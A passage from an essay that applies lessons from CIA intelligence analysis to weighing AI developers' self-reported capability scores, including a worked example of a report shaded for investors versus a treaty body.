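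If confirmation makes a plot more likely, a lack of confirmation has to make it less likely. An analyst who becomes more suspicious in both cases has stopped learning from the evidence. To guard against this, the analyst can write down, before looking, what finding would reduce the suspicion. For example, someone who thinks a developer fakes its scores might agree to drop the charge if outsiders get similar scores on new questions.

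The CIA study could not measure how many sources the agency lost, but it notes that nearly all of its best Soviet sources had volunteered. Oleg Penkovsky, who later exposed Khrushchev's missile bluff, had so much trouble offering his help to American officials that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower.

Heuer cites Barton Whaley's research on ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were fake and five were real. The recipients believed all five fakes and dismissed four of the real sets as fakes. They were right in one case, while random guessing would have been right in about five, though ten cases are too few to say how often such mistakes happen. Heuer also cites November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat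 came, and Egypt and Israel later made peace.

Being more alert doesn't necessarily help, because people tend to suspect evidence that contradicts what they already believe. Heuer discusses a study of five surprise attacks, including China's entry into the Korean War, in which analysts had specific warnings and explained them away. But he notes that the study left out cases where analysts were right to ignore alarming signs. Taking every warning more seriously would also produce more false alarms.

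Overcorrecting is another danger. An editor's introduction to Heuer's *Nosenko*, which defends the defector, suggests that rejecting Angleton's methods contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who really was spying for Moscow.

### One report, two audiences

A hypothetical developer reports that its model scored 75 on a 100-point hacking test, that the model can't carry out an attack without human help, and that the company has 20,000 chips. Two newspapers repeat the score. Before reading the report, outsiders expected a score of about 50, with a spread of 10, and thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model could attack without help.

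Suppose the developer wrote the report for investors, to whom it exaggerates scores by 8 points on average. Then suppose it instead sent the same report to a treaty body that imposes extra duties on models scoring 80 or more. It understates scores to that body by 8 points on average, so b is −8. The spread is 6 in both cases.

| Claim | If written for investors | If written for the treaty body |
|---|---|---|
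| Score of 75 | About 62.5, give or take 5 | About 74, give or take 5 |
| No attacks without human help | 7% chance that it can attack alone | 24% chance that it can attack alone |
| 20,000 chips | Probably the most it has, perhaps including orders | Probably the least it has, perhaps leaving out some types |
| Newspapers repeat the score | No extra weight | No extra weight |

The treaty body also has to consider how wrong its estimate could be. The reported 75 is below the threshold, but by this calculation there is about a 13 percent chance that the true score is above 80. If missing such a model would do more than eight times as much harm as an inspection, the treaty body should inspect. The real chance may be higher, because a developer whose model scores 85 has much more reason to understate the score than one whose model scores 60, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

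The treaty body should also ask how hard the developer tried to get a high score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that three developers described their tests of chemical and biological abilities inconsistently, and recommended that developers provide example questions and detailed elicitation conditions. For the hacking test, the treaty body would ask which scaffold the developer used, how much computing and how many attempts it allowed the model, and whether scores were still rising when the test ended.

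If the developer published the report for everyone, readers would have to work out which audience it had in mind. Readers who expected a true score of 50 would expect a developer trying to look strong to report 58, and one trying to look weak to report 42. If they had considered both motives equally likely, a reported score of 75 would make the first about 19 times as likely as the second, and they would estimate the true score at about 63. But if they had expected a true score of 70, the first motive would be less than twice as likely as the second, and readers would learn little from the report about what the developer wanted them to believe.
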